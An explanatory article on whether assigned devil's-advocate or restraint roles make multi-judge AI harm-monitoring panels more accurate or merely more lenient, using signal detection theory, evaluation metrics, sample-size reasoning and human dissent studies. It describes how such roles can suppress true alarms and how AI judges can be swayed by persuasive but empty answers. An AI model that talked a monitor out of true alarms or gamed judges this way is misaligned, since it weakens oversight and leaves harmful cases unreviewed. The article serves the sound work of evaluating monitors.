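# Do assigned adversarial roles make AI monitoring panels more accurate or more lenient?

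## Monitoring panels and the judge who argues for restraint

A harm monitor is an AI system that reads conversations, outputs or actions and decides whether to raise an alarm about harm. Companies that run chatbots use such monitors because their users send far more messages than staff could read. Some monitors are single models, and others are panels, in which the system combines the arguments or verdicts of two or more AI judges into one decision. Some panel designs include a restraint role, which instructs one member to argue against raising an alarm in every case, much as a defence lawyer argues for a client whether or not the client is guilty. This role might help a panel tell harmful cases from harmless ones, or it might just make the panel raise fewer alarms, including true ones.

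### What happens after an alarm

The quickest consequence of an alarm is a blocked response. OpenAI's July 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) for its GPT-5.6 models describes a monitor with two tiers. A fast classifier first picks out conversations that touch on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. A slower model, trained to reason about safety, then decides which category of threat, if any, a response belongs to, and blocks high-risk responses. On a test set of deliberately hard cases, the two tiers together caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

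An alarm can also trigger human review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who read the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer investigation or decide that the user should be banned. The company notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for judging the number of referrals. Milder outcomes include warnings and account restrictions, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes how users can appeal.

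False alarms are easier to correct than missed cases. A false alarm may interrupt a chemistry student or expose a private conversation to a stranger, but a reviewer can dismiss it and the student can appeal. A missed case often gets no further review. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* states that review by its human experts "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse". Other users can also report abuse, but someone planning a poisoning is unlikely to report his own chat. A panel member who talks the others out of a true alarm may therefore also keep the case from reviewers who could have corrected the error.

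### Why an operator would use several judges

*When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a review of AI systems that evaluate other AI systems, gives the usual reasons for using several judges instead of one. A single model brings only one point of view and has its own biases, such as a preference for long answers or for phrasing like its own. It can also be fooled. Researchers got high rankings from a judge based on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with a meaningless answer written in a persuasive style. Several judges may cancel out one another's biases, much as several human markers do.

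The simplest way to combine judges is a vote. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a study of AI systems that review scientific papers, is an example from outside harm monitoring. The researchers planted errors in papers and had three judges, one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decide which errors each AI reviewer had found. Doubtful cases went to a second stage, in which the judges also received the paper itself. About 35% of the planted errors went to this stage, mostly because the panel was uncertain and less often because its members disagreed.

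Operators also use panels when false alarms overwhelm their staff. MagicSchool, a company that sells AI tools to schools, had AI judges check its products' responses for failures such as mishandled student safety. According to *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026), a second model re-examined the 140,000 failures that the judges had reported over six months and failed to corroborate 94% of them. The team then had a judge model read the same case up to five times, depending on the type of failure, and raised a flag only if every reading ended in a fail. It also changed some of the judge models and softened the instructions. For ten of the 21 types of failure, including student safety, the judge now had to pass any case that was a judgment call.

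After the three changes, flags on a test set of 2,482 cases fell from 4,002 to 88 (one case can draw several flags), while the number of flags that pointed to a real failure rose from 24 to 43. The panel still flagged all 570 cases in a second set, which the team had written to contain blatant failures. But the team had dropped borderline cases from that set, so the result doesn't measure how many subtler failures the panel now misses. Because the three changes were made together, their separate effects are also hard to tell apart. MagicSchool's judges work after the fact, for product analysts, and do not block anything. Still, the example shows that an operator can make a panel much more restrained without assigning any judge to argue for restraint.

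### A question about a toxic chemical

In other panels the judges argue with one another. Suppose a user asks a chatbot, without giving a reason, how much of a certain pesticide would kill an adult and whether the victim would taste it. The question could come from a crime writer or a poisoner, and the monitor has to decide whether to raise an alarm.

The steps below follow Aetheria, a content-safety system that He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built at China Telecom's research institute. The system first converts the material to plain text, replacing any image with a description. One agent then looks up similar past cases and notes how they differ from the current one, for instance that an earlier user had named a target.

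Next, one agent argues that the case is dangerous. It might say that a poisoner would need to know about a lethal dose and a faint taste, and that even if the user had stated a harmless motive, the information would be no less useful to others. It also gives a risk score between 0 and 1, say 0.8. A second agent argues for an innocent reading. It might reply that crime writers often ask such things, that safety documents list toxic doses, and that nobody in the conversation has threatened anyone. Its score might be 0.2. In a second round, each agent answers the other. The first says that readers of safety documents seldom need to know about taste, and the second replies that a parent might if a child had got into the shed.

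The exchange then goes to the deciding judge, the panel member (or, in other designs, the voting rule) that gives the final verdict. In Aetheria, this judge applies three rules in order. If the agent for innocence has given sufficient evidence of a harmless context, the content counts as safe. Otherwise, if the agent for danger has identified a concrete violation, such as usable instructions for harm, it counts as unsafe. If neither side has made its case, it counts as safe. The verdict on the pesticide question depends heavily on what the judge accepts as sufficient evidence under the first rule, because the agent for innocence has shown only that a crime writer could have typed the same words, not that the user is one.

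He and colleagues include their own case about a dangerous chemical, in which the agent arguing for innocence concedes in the second round. Their instructions let the agent raise its risk score when strong new evidence of harm appears that no safe context can explain. An agent held strictly to a restraint role could not concede, and would keep defending the crime-writer interpretation even if the user had named a victim.

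### Four roles that share a name

People call several different things a devil's advocate, and they affect a panel in different ways.

One assigned role is a critic who looks for faults. In DEBATE, an evaluation system that Yu describes, one agent proposes a score for a piece of text and a critic, called a "devil's advocate", searches that score for errors. This critic has no fixed side, so its objections push towards severity if the first score was too lenient. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that sort security alerts into real attacks and false positives, prints the instructions for a similar critic. They include the line "You are not here to disagree by default", and the critic may agree with the investigator. But it must set a high bar for dismissing an alert, because a closed alert may get no further human review, and on that point it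 works against restraint.

The restraint role proper is an advocate with a fixed side and, in the plain version, no vote. Designers assign the side in the prompt. In the one printed in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), an agent is told which answer to defend, that another agent will defend the alternative, and that a judge will decide. The agent is also told to adopt valid points from its opponent, which softens the assignment. Published harm judges with a defender agent also vary in how strictly they keep to this role. In the system Lin, Shen and colleagues tested in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the defender offers alternative interpretations of a chatbot's response and then issues its own risk rating. The debate can stop early if that rating matches the critic's.

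A judge who votes for restraint may never address the other judges and may affect the outcome only through its vote. The effect of that vote depends on the voting rule. If one of three judges always votes against an alarm and the majority decides, both of the others must vote for an alarm to raise one. Under MagicSchool's rule, where every reading must end in a fail, one such judge would prevent the panel from ever raising an alarm.

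Another kind of reviewer can cancel an alarm. For two of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI uses classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. When the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen and a separate check examines the content. If the check finds no harm, the text resumes. The human reviewers who dismiss flags can also cancel alarms, at a later stage. Such reviewers see only cases that have already raised an alarm, so they cannot add new alarms. They are not required to take the user's side, though, and can confirm an alarm instead of canceling it.

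These differences limit how far evidence about one role applies to another. If a critic improves a panel by catching lenient scores, that is weak evidence of how an advocate who always asks for leniency would affect the panel.

### The argument for accuracy and the argument for leniency

The case that a restraint role makes a panel more accurate rests on three premises:

1. The panel overlooks innocent explanations.
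2. An assigned advocate brings them out.
3. The deciding judge gives them more weight when they are true.

If all three hold, the role removes false alarms and keeps most true ones. He et al. reason this way when they credit their agent that argues for innocence with filtering out false positives.

Some evidence suggests that AI judges are too quick to find fault. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check finished work, found that they wrongly flagged 39% of correct items, and 60% when they also received a detailed record of how the work was done. The models were looking for errors rather than harm, so the figures do not transfer directly. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it described cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points without an advocate. If an advocate merely supplies missing context, better-prepared evidence might therefore do the same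 job more easily. The second premise holds only if the advocate finds explanations that fit the particular case, since a stock list of excuses would give the judge no new information. The third premise is the hardest for the panel to meet, because almost any alarming message has some innocent reading and the judge has to sense which readings are true, often from the same few lines of text that the advocate had.

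The opposed argument, that the role makes a panel more lenient, also has three premises:

1. The role argues for restraint in harmful cases too.
2. Argument moves judges whether or not it is true.
3. Nothing pushes back with equal force.

If these assumptions hold, the panel raises fewer false alarms, but its hit rate, the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, also falls.

The first of these premises is true by definition, at least for a role without the exit that Aetheria allows. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) offers suggestive evidence for the second. It studies AI auditors that look for the culprit when a chain of AI agents produces faulty work. The researchers told the auditor that there might be no defect and that reporting none was a correct answer. In chains of Anthropic's Claude models, the auditor still named a culprit in 62.6% of the defect-free cases in which an agent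 had raised a false alarm, but in only 40.4% of cases with a real defect. Its verdicts followed what other agents had alleged more closely than what had gone wrong. These allegations pushed the auditor towards blame, however, and the result doesn't show whether a plea of innocence would sway a judge as easily.

The third premise depends on how the operator builds the panel. Aetheria's deciding judge considers the innocent reading first and treats unclear cases as safe. This favors restraint even when both agents argue equally well, so the premise can hold in the pesticide case even though one agent argues for danger. An operator could reverse the order of the rules, or the default, and keep the same two advocates.

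Most of the disagreement is between the third premise for accuracy and the second for leniency. In their extreme forms they contradict each other, because the judge responds either to whether an innocent explanation is true or merely to the fact that someone has offered one. A real judge may respond to both. If it gave a true explanation a lot of weight and a false one a little less, a panel with an advocate would clear the crime writer somewhat more often than the poisoner, and would clear both more often than a panel without an advocate.

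## How to tell better accuracy from greater leniency

A restraint role reduces false alarms whether it improves the panel's judgment or only makes the panel more lenient, and either effect can raise the share of correct verdicts. Signal detection theory provides a measure that distinguishes the two effects, because it stays the same when the panel merely demands more evidence before every alarm.

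### Hits, false alarms and two bell curves

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 conversations, 100 are harmful, so the base rate, or share of harmful cases, is 1%. Panel A raises an alarm on 90 of the 100 harmful conversations and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones, which gives it a hit rate H of 90% and a false-alarm rate F of 10%. Its precision, the share of alarms that point to real harm, is only 90 in 1,080, or 8.3%. Precision is this low mostly because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so a 10% false-alarm rate produces 11 false alarms for every true one.

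Signal detection theory assumes that the panel reduces each case to a single amount of evidence for harm. The amounts for harmless cases form a bell curve, and those for harmful cases form a second, overlapping bell curve with a higher average. The panel raises an alarm whenever the evidence exceeds its threshold.

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28, z(10%) is −1.28 and z(2%) is −2.05. Panel A's false-alarm rate of 10% means that its threshold lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle of the harmless curve. Its hit rate of 90% means that the same threshold lies 1.28 below the middle of the harmful curve. The two middles are therefore 2.56 apart. This distance is d', the measure of discrimination:

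d' = z(H) − z(F)

The measure of the threshold, c, is the distance from the halfway point between the two middles to the place where the panel starts raising alarms:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

For panel A, c is 0. A positive c means leniency, and a negative one means that the panel is quick to raise alarms.

Language models differ in both respects. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied these formulas to models deciding whether a request called for a software tool. Two of them, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64 (the average of a model's accuracy on cases that needed the tool and its accuracy on cases that did not). But gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

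The researchers also nudged the internal activity of copies of four models towards acting, then trained the original models to imitate those copies. This moved the models' thresholds for acting with no significant change in discrimination. Accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for models that had been too ready to act. An instruction to argue for restraint might move a panel's threshold in the opposite direction, and an operator who looked only at accuracy could mistake the result for better judgment.

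### Three panels and the price of a miss

Suppose a restraint role only raises panel A's threshold, bringing its false-alarm rate down to 2%. The threshold is now 2.05 standard deviations above the middle of the harmless curve. The middles of the two curves are still 2.56 apart, so the threshold is 0.51 below the middle of the harmful curve. About 69.5% of the harmful curve lies above that point, so the panel catches roughly 70 harmful cases where it used to catch 90. Yet its share of correct verdicts rises from 90% to 97.7%, because it makes 792 fewer mistakes about harmless conversations and about 20 more about harmful ones.

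A more discriminating panel might reach the same false-alarm rate and still catch 90 harmful cases. Its d' would be about 3.3, and 97.9% of its verdicts would be correct, barely more than for the lenient panel.

| | Panel A | Lenient panel | Discriminating panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 100 harmful cases) | 90 | 69.5 | 90 |
| False alarms (of 9,900 harmless cases) | 990 | 198 | 198 |
| d' | 2.56 | 2.56 | 3.34 |
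| c | 0 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Correct verdicts | 90.0% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| Precision | 8.3% | 26.0% | 31.3% |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Balanced accuracy | 90.0% | 83.7% | 94.0% |

The discriminating panel also has a higher c than panel A, although it misses no more cases, because the halfway point between the curves shifts when they move apart. If c rises after an operator adds a restraint role, that does not prove the panel is raising fewer true alarms, so c should be interpreted together with d'.

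The discriminating panel is better than panel A however the two kinds of error are weighted, because it has fewer false alarms and no more misses. The lenient panel has 792 fewer false alarms than panel A but misses about 20.5 more harmful cases, so it is better only if a miss is less than 792 ÷ 20.5, or about 39, times as bad as a false alarm. That depends on what follows an alarm. If a reviewer can dismiss each false alarm in a minute, 39 of them take less than an hour, and few operators would accept a missed poisoning to save that time. They might accept one if each false alarm sent the police to someone's door.

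*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) recommends net benefit, a measure used in medicine to weigh hits against false alarms. It divides the number of false alarms by the number that would be as bad as one miss, then subtracts the result from the number of hits. If 100 false alarms are as bad as one miss, panel A scores 90 − 9.9, or about 80, and the lenient panel scores about 68. If ten false alarms are as bad as one miss, the lenient panel scores about 50 and panel A scores −9, so the operator would do better with no monitor than with panel A. The discriminating panel scores highest in both cases, with 88 and 70.

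### When the harmful cases vary more than the harmless ones

The formula for d' assumes both bell curves have the same spread. Harmful conversations may well vary more than harmless ones, from a blatant request for poison to a hint that makes sense only in context. If so, d' changes even when only the threshold moves.

In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) asked 31 airport screeners to search X-ray images first as they would at work and then more suspiciously, clearing a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. The researchers excluded ten screeners who hardly changed their behaviour. Among the rest, hits on familiar weapons rose from 79% to 90% and false alarms from 9% to 25%, while d' fell from 2.25 to 2.01. Eye tracking gave no sign that these screeners searched less well when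 more suspicious. They looked at the hidden weapon in 71% of the images at first and 74% when more suspicious.

For unequal spreads there is an adjusted measure,

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

where s is the spread of the harmless curve divided by that of the harmful one. With s set to 0.6, a value from earlier baggage studies, the screeners' discrimination was 2.03 before and 2.08 after, practically unchanged. In a second experiment, confidence ratings from 122 screeners gave an average s of 0.54.

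Just as the screeners' d' fell when they became more suspicious, a panel's d' would rise if it became more lenient. If s were 0.6 for panel A, raising its threshold to a false-alarm rate of 2% would leave a hit rate of about 79% and increase d' from 2.56 to 2.87. The operator would conclude that the restraint role had made the panel more accurate, when it had only made the panel more reluctant to raise an alarm.

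*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found the same pattern when testing how well three small language models' confidence separated their right answers to trivia questions from their wrong ones. The ratio of spreads, s, estimated from the curve of hits against false alarms, ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9. It may be different for harm monitors. To estimate it, an operator needs either graded scores from the panel or results at several thresholds, because a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates isn't enough.

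Cacioli also found that temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, changed both the threshold and discrimination. He had expected it to change only the threshold. A measured effect on the threshold therefore doesn't rule out an effect on discrimination, even for a setting that seems likely to affect only one.

### Why a single score is not enough

Percent correct counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. At a base rate of 1%, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99% of the time and beat all three panels in the table.

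F1 and Cohen's kappa avoid that absurdity, since both are zero for a silent monitor. F1 combines precision and hit rate as 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). Kappa compares two sets of labels, such as a panel's verdicts and the truth. *AdversaBench* (2026), a system for finding prompts that make language models fail, gives the formula for kappa as (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. Both scores are more than twice as high for the lenient panel as for panel A, although the two panels discriminate equally well.

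The ranking also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless cases. On a test set with equal numbers of each, panel A would be right 90% of the time and the lenient panel 84%. F1 would fall from 0.90 to 0.81 and kappa from 0.80 to 0.67. The same restraint role would therefore lower accuracy on this set and raise it on the other.

Researchers who evaluate AI judges disagree about whether to use kappa when one label is rare. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tests judges of chatbot responses to people with psychosis, uses kappa instead of F1 on the grounds that kappa handles imbalance better. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because it can be very low on skewed data even when the raters agree on almost every case. In the 10,000-case example, the choice between kappa and F1 doesn't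 matter because both give the lenient panel the higher score.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two real judges of safety violations at Meta. On 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations, the first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses. The second caught 57% and cleared 92%. Accuracy and F1 both ranked the second judge higher, but balanced accuracy favored the first. By the formulas above, d' is about 1.74 for the first judge and 1.58 for the second, a gap that could easily be chance with so few violations. The first judge's c is 0.17 and the second's is 0.61, so the second is mainly more lenient. It raised 64 fewer false alarms but missed 16 more violations, so it would be the better choice only if a miss were less than four times as bad as a false alarm.

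Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy because it does not change with the base rate. Their argument is sound for their purpose, which was to find judges that could compare how often different models misbehave. But balanced accuracy also builds in a weighting of misses against false alarms. With 99 harmless cases for every harmful one, it counts one miss as heavily as 99 false alarms, so it ranks panel A above the lenient panel. An operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms would wrongly choose panel A by following it.

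### Stated probabilities and the Brier score

Some panels give a probability of harm as well as a verdict. A panel is calibrated if its probabilities match how often harm is present, so that about 60% of the cases it scores at 60% are harmful. Calibration is different from discrimination, which is the ability to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. If 1% of conversations are harmful, a panel that gave every conversation a 1% probability of harm would be perfectly calibrated but would have no discrimination.

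The Brier score covers both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, and lower is better. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows how to take it apart. Sort the cases into groups by stated probability. Let group k contain a share w_k of all cases, let p_k be its stated probability and q_k the share of its cases that are really harmful. The average squared error within the group is

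q_k(1 − p_k)² + (1 − q_k)p_k² = (p_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k)

The term (p_k − q_k)² is the error in the stated probability. The other term is the uncertainty that remains inside the group, and averaged over all groups it equals the total uncertainty minus whatever the sorting has removed. If b is the base rate, then

Brier score = Σ w_k(p_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k(q_k − b)² + b(1 − b)

The three parts are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better, and a calibrated panel has a reliability of zero. Resolution is high when the groups differ a lot in how much harm they contain. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses the same split for models that judge safety.

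Confidence scores can be well calibrated but have poor resolution, meaning that they do little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several ways to estimate whether a small model's answers were correct. When the model stated its own confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was only 0.07, but resolution was 0.012. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state had a gap of 0.22 and a resolution of 0.064, about five times as high. An operator can correct the classifier's calibration afterwards by adjusting its scores without changing their order, but this kind of adjustment can't fix poor resolution because the answers keep the same ranking.

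If an advocate's plea for restraint lowered every probability a judge assigned but kept the cases in the same order, the operator could undo the effect completely by recalibrating. The advocate's role improves discrimination only if it reorders the cases so that more of the harmful ones rank above the harmless ones.

The Brier score works less well on verdicts given without probabilities. If an alarm counts as a probability of 1 and no alarm as 0, the score is simply the error rate, as Assel and colleagues point out, and it has all the faults of percent correct. In their example, a cancer has spread in 20% of patients and is dangerous to miss but easy to treat. A test that catches 50% of these patients and clears 95% of the others gets a Brier score of 0.14. A test that catches 95% and clears 50% gets a much worse score, 0.41, although doctors would prefer it.

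Resolution has the same weakness once a panel has reduced its scores to alarm or no alarm. It would be about 0.0007 for panel A and 0.0017 for the lenient panel, even though the panels differ only in their thresholds. An operator should therefore calculate resolution from the probabilities, before applying the threshold.

### A fair comparison

To test a restraint role, the operator can run the same cases through the panel with and without the role, keeping everything else the same, including the computing budget. An advocate adds model calls and gives the deciding judge more to read, and repeated readings can improve a panel on their own, so the version without the role should get as many calls.

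Two more versions of the panel help explain any difference the restraint role makes. One adds a neutral judge who comments on the case. If this works as well as the restraint role, the benefit came from having another reader. The other adds a judge who always argues for an alarm. If d' stays the same while the restraint role lowers both hits and false alarms and the alarm-arguing judge raises both, the two roles only move the threshold. If both roles improve discrimination, the benefit comes from hearing an argument, whichever side it takes, and the operator could choose the side that loses fewer true alarms.

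The wording of the question also needs checking. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models the same questions in reversed forms, such as whether using a tool would be a mistake. Four of the models were reluctant mainly because they preferred the word "No". A panel that answers "Is this conversation harmful?" could look lenient for the same reason. Asking it whether the conversation is safe would reveal this preference.

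The most informative step is to set the panels' thresholds so that their false-alarm rates match. Suppose the panel with the restraint role has a false-alarm rate of 2% and a hit rate of 80%. Panel A has a higher hit rate, 90%, but its false-alarm rate is 10%. If the operator raised panel A's threshold until its false-alarm rate was also 2%, it would catch only 69.5% of harmful cases, so the role adds about ten hits per 100 harmful cases. If the operator instead lowered the threshold of the panel with the role until its false-alarm rate was 10%, that panel would catch about 95%. If the panel with the role had caught only 69.5% at 2%, the operator could have had the same result without the advocate by raising panel A's threshold. Comparing measured hit rates at the same false-alarm rate also avoids assuming equal spreads, because it uses no bell curves.

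Matching requires graded scores, which models do not always provide. In the experiment by Alves and Vermeersch, a model that judged answers in a separate call used only 13 different scores for 10,705 answers. With so few scores, there may be no threshold that gives exactly 2%. Running each case several times and counting the alarms would give a finer scale. Collot and colleagues also advise choosing the threshold on one set of labelled cases and measuring performance on another, since a threshold that fits one set by luck will look better on that set than it is.

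The matching also needs many harmless conversations, though these are easy to find. If the true false-alarm rate is 2%, a sample of 1,000 harmless cases can easily show a rate from about 1.1% to 2.9%. Over that range, panel A's hit rate would vary from 61% to 75% with no change in discrimination. With 10,000 harmless cases, the hit rate would vary only from 67% to 71%.

Someone also has to decide which cases are harmful, including among those that raised no alarm. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) describes the example of breast magnetic resonance imaging. Early reports in the 1990s covered only a few cases that had gone on to biopsy, and the technique kept a reputation for false alarms for a couple of decades. A harm monitor has a similar problem if its only labels come from reviewers who read flagged conversations.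 Precision is easy to measure from those labels, but the hit rate isn't, because the misses are all in conversations that nobody read. Whoever labels the test cases should also not see the panel's debate, because the advocate may persuade them too.

### How many harmful cases a test needs

Suppose the role lowers the hit rate from 90% to 80%. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting such a fall and accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of cases. If the errors of the two versions are unrelated, it becomes

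N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The test therefore needs about 200 harmful cases in each arm. At a base rate of 1%, finding 200 requires labelling about 20,000 randomly chosen conversations. An operator will usually collect harmful cases in some other way and then calculate precision and costs for the real base rate. This works only if the collected cases are about as hard to recognise as those that occur in practice.

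Running both versions on the same 196 cases gives as many results as splitting 392 cases between them. Monti and colleagues give a similar example from radiology. Comparing accuracies of 95% and 90% takes 438 patients if everyone gets both tests, but 870 (435 in each group) if each patient gets only one.

The required number of cases falls further because both versions tend to miss the same difficult ones. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 196 to 102. On the public leaderboard that Kotawala analysed, pairing typically cut the required number by a factor of 2.15. He also warns that three of the five common sample-size calculators he examined lead to half the correct number if the user applies the usual correction for pairing to their output. In one example they gave 515 cases where the test needed 1,028.

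The calculation for paired cases uses only the cases on which the two versions differ. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, explains that items both versions get right or both get wrong carry no information about which is better. Suppose that in 100 harmful cases, adding the role makes the panel miss 12 it would otherwise have flagged and flag 2 it would otherwise have missed. The hit rate falls by ten percentage points. McNemar's test, the standard one for paired verdicts, gives the probability that 14 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 2. That probability is about 1.3%, so the fall is unlikely to be chance. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* recommends this test as the first step in analysing such a study, followed by d' and c.

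A small test can easily give false reassurance. With 50 harmful cases and a correlation of 0.5, it would miss a ten-point fall in the hit rate about half the time, so finding no fall is weak evidence that the role doesn't reduce true alarms. Variants of the same case make the test even less reliable, because 200 harmful conversations written from ten templates contain much less information than 200 unrelated ones. When Kotawala accounted for the similarity between questions on the same subject, the test could not reliably separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs in one top ten, up from four.

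### How often a judge disagrees with itself

A language model may give a different verdict when it reads the same case again, so some differences between a panel with a restraint role and one without it would appear even if the role had no effect. Rerunning each panel on the same cases shows how many differences to expect from this variation alone.

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured this for AI judges in a wargame. The players made 378 scripted moves over nine games. For each move, a player stated the odds of success, the judge set a difficulty, and the roll of a 20-sided die decided whether the move succeeded. Epstein kept the moves and rolls fixed and changed only the judging. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the difficulty was 9 and the player got a bonus of 2, so the move succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, free to set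 its own difficulty, chose 12 with no bonus, so the move failed.

Six weeks after the first run, he had the same judges rule on the same moves again, and he called the share of changed outcomes the noise floor. When the judges could only adjust the rulebook's difficulty, the floor was 2.9% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 6.1% for Gemini. When they set the difficulty themselves, it was 15.9% for Opus 5 and 13.5% for Gemini. These figures also include the effects of any changes the providers made to the models during the six weeks.

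Two identical judges would still disagree at about their common noise floor, so a difference between two judges is evidence of an effect only if it exceeds the average of their floors. When the judges were free to set the difficulty, replacing Opus with Gemini changed 17.5% of the outcomes. The average floor was 14.7%, which leaves 2.8 points for the change of judge, and nine games were too few to confirm even that. The same calculation would apply to a restraint role. If the panel changed 4% of its verdicts on a rerun without the role and 6% with it, a 5% difference between the versions would be no evidence of an effect. The operator should calculate this separately for harmful cases, because they are so rare that a floor for all 10,000 conversations would mostly describe the harmless ones.

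Totals can also hide changes in individual rulings. In Epstein's experiment, a panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful moves rose by only 8 because the changes went in both directions. A restraint role could likewise replace true alarms with false ones while barely changing the number of alarms. The wargame had no correct answers, so Epstein could measure how much the rulings changed but not whether they improved. A test of a harm monitor therefore needs labelled cases as well as reruns.

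Averaging over reruns makes a comparison more precise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a worked example in which drawing more responses to each question reduced the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. But reruns do not replace additional cases, because they show only how the panel varies on the harmful conversations already in the test.

Epstein also checked whether the reruns changed the exercise's four published findings. One finding, based on 15 rulings, changed for every judge he reran. Another, based on 190, changed in only one game, in one of the four set-ups he repeated. A monitor's hit rate depends only on the harmful cases, so in a test on 10,000 ordinary conversations it is based on about 100 verdicts.

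## Assigned dissent and sincere dissent in human groups

The argument that a restraint role makes a panel more accurate needs an advocate who brings out innocent explanations that the other judges would have missed. Psychologists and management researchers have spent decades testing a similar idea on people. They have one member of a group object to what the others favour, then look at what the others think, read or decide. Their experiments distinguish assigned dissent, which someone voices because a role requires it, from held dissent, which someone voices out of belief. (Researchers usually call held dissent authentic or genuine.)

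The Catholic Church has used both assigned and sincere dissent. From 1587, an official known as the devil's advocate argued against each candidate for sainthood. The Church dropped the traditional post in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had already called her a fraud, to argue against her. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this story in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). Businesses and intelligence agencies later adopted the devil's advocate role too.

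Chiang (2024) says the advocate is meant to provoke debate and make a group explore more views. On this account, the benefit comes from the arguments, so it shouldn't matter who makes them or why. Nemeth, in *Minority Influence Theory*, values sincere dissent for a different reason. Someone who persistently disagrees makes the majority think about the question afresh, which can help even when the dissenter is wrong.

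There is also a statistical reason to give sincere dissent more weight. Suppose a judge on a monitoring panel, left to itself, objects to an alarm in 60% of harmless cases and 15% of harmful ones. Its objection is four times as likely in a harmless case, so the other judges should become less sure of harm even before reading its reasons. A judge assigned a restraint role objects in every case, harmless or harmful, so the other judges can learn only from its reasons, not from the fact that it objects.

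### The same words from a devil's advocate

Nemeth and her students compared the two kinds of dissent in two studies published in 2001. In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, and everyone started out in favour of less than $150,000. The messages each participant read actually came from a program. Two of the supposed colleagues agreed with the participant. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, sincerely favoured a much higher sum, or argued for the higher sum because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments.

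Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position, an effect called bolstering. The study measured breadth of thought, and a personal injury case has no correct sum to check the result against. Nemeth also describes a comparison between the two kinds of dissenter, but an operator deciding whether to add a devil's advocate needs to know whether one leaves people more one-sided than no dissenter at all.

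In the second study, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested whether a more believable advocate would do better. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. In one condition, nobody knew the devil's advocate's real opinion. In a second, everybody knew she disagreed with what she was arguing, and in a third, everybody knew she believed it. The researchers compared all three with a dissenter who had not been asked to play a role. The advocates and the dissenter again used the same words.

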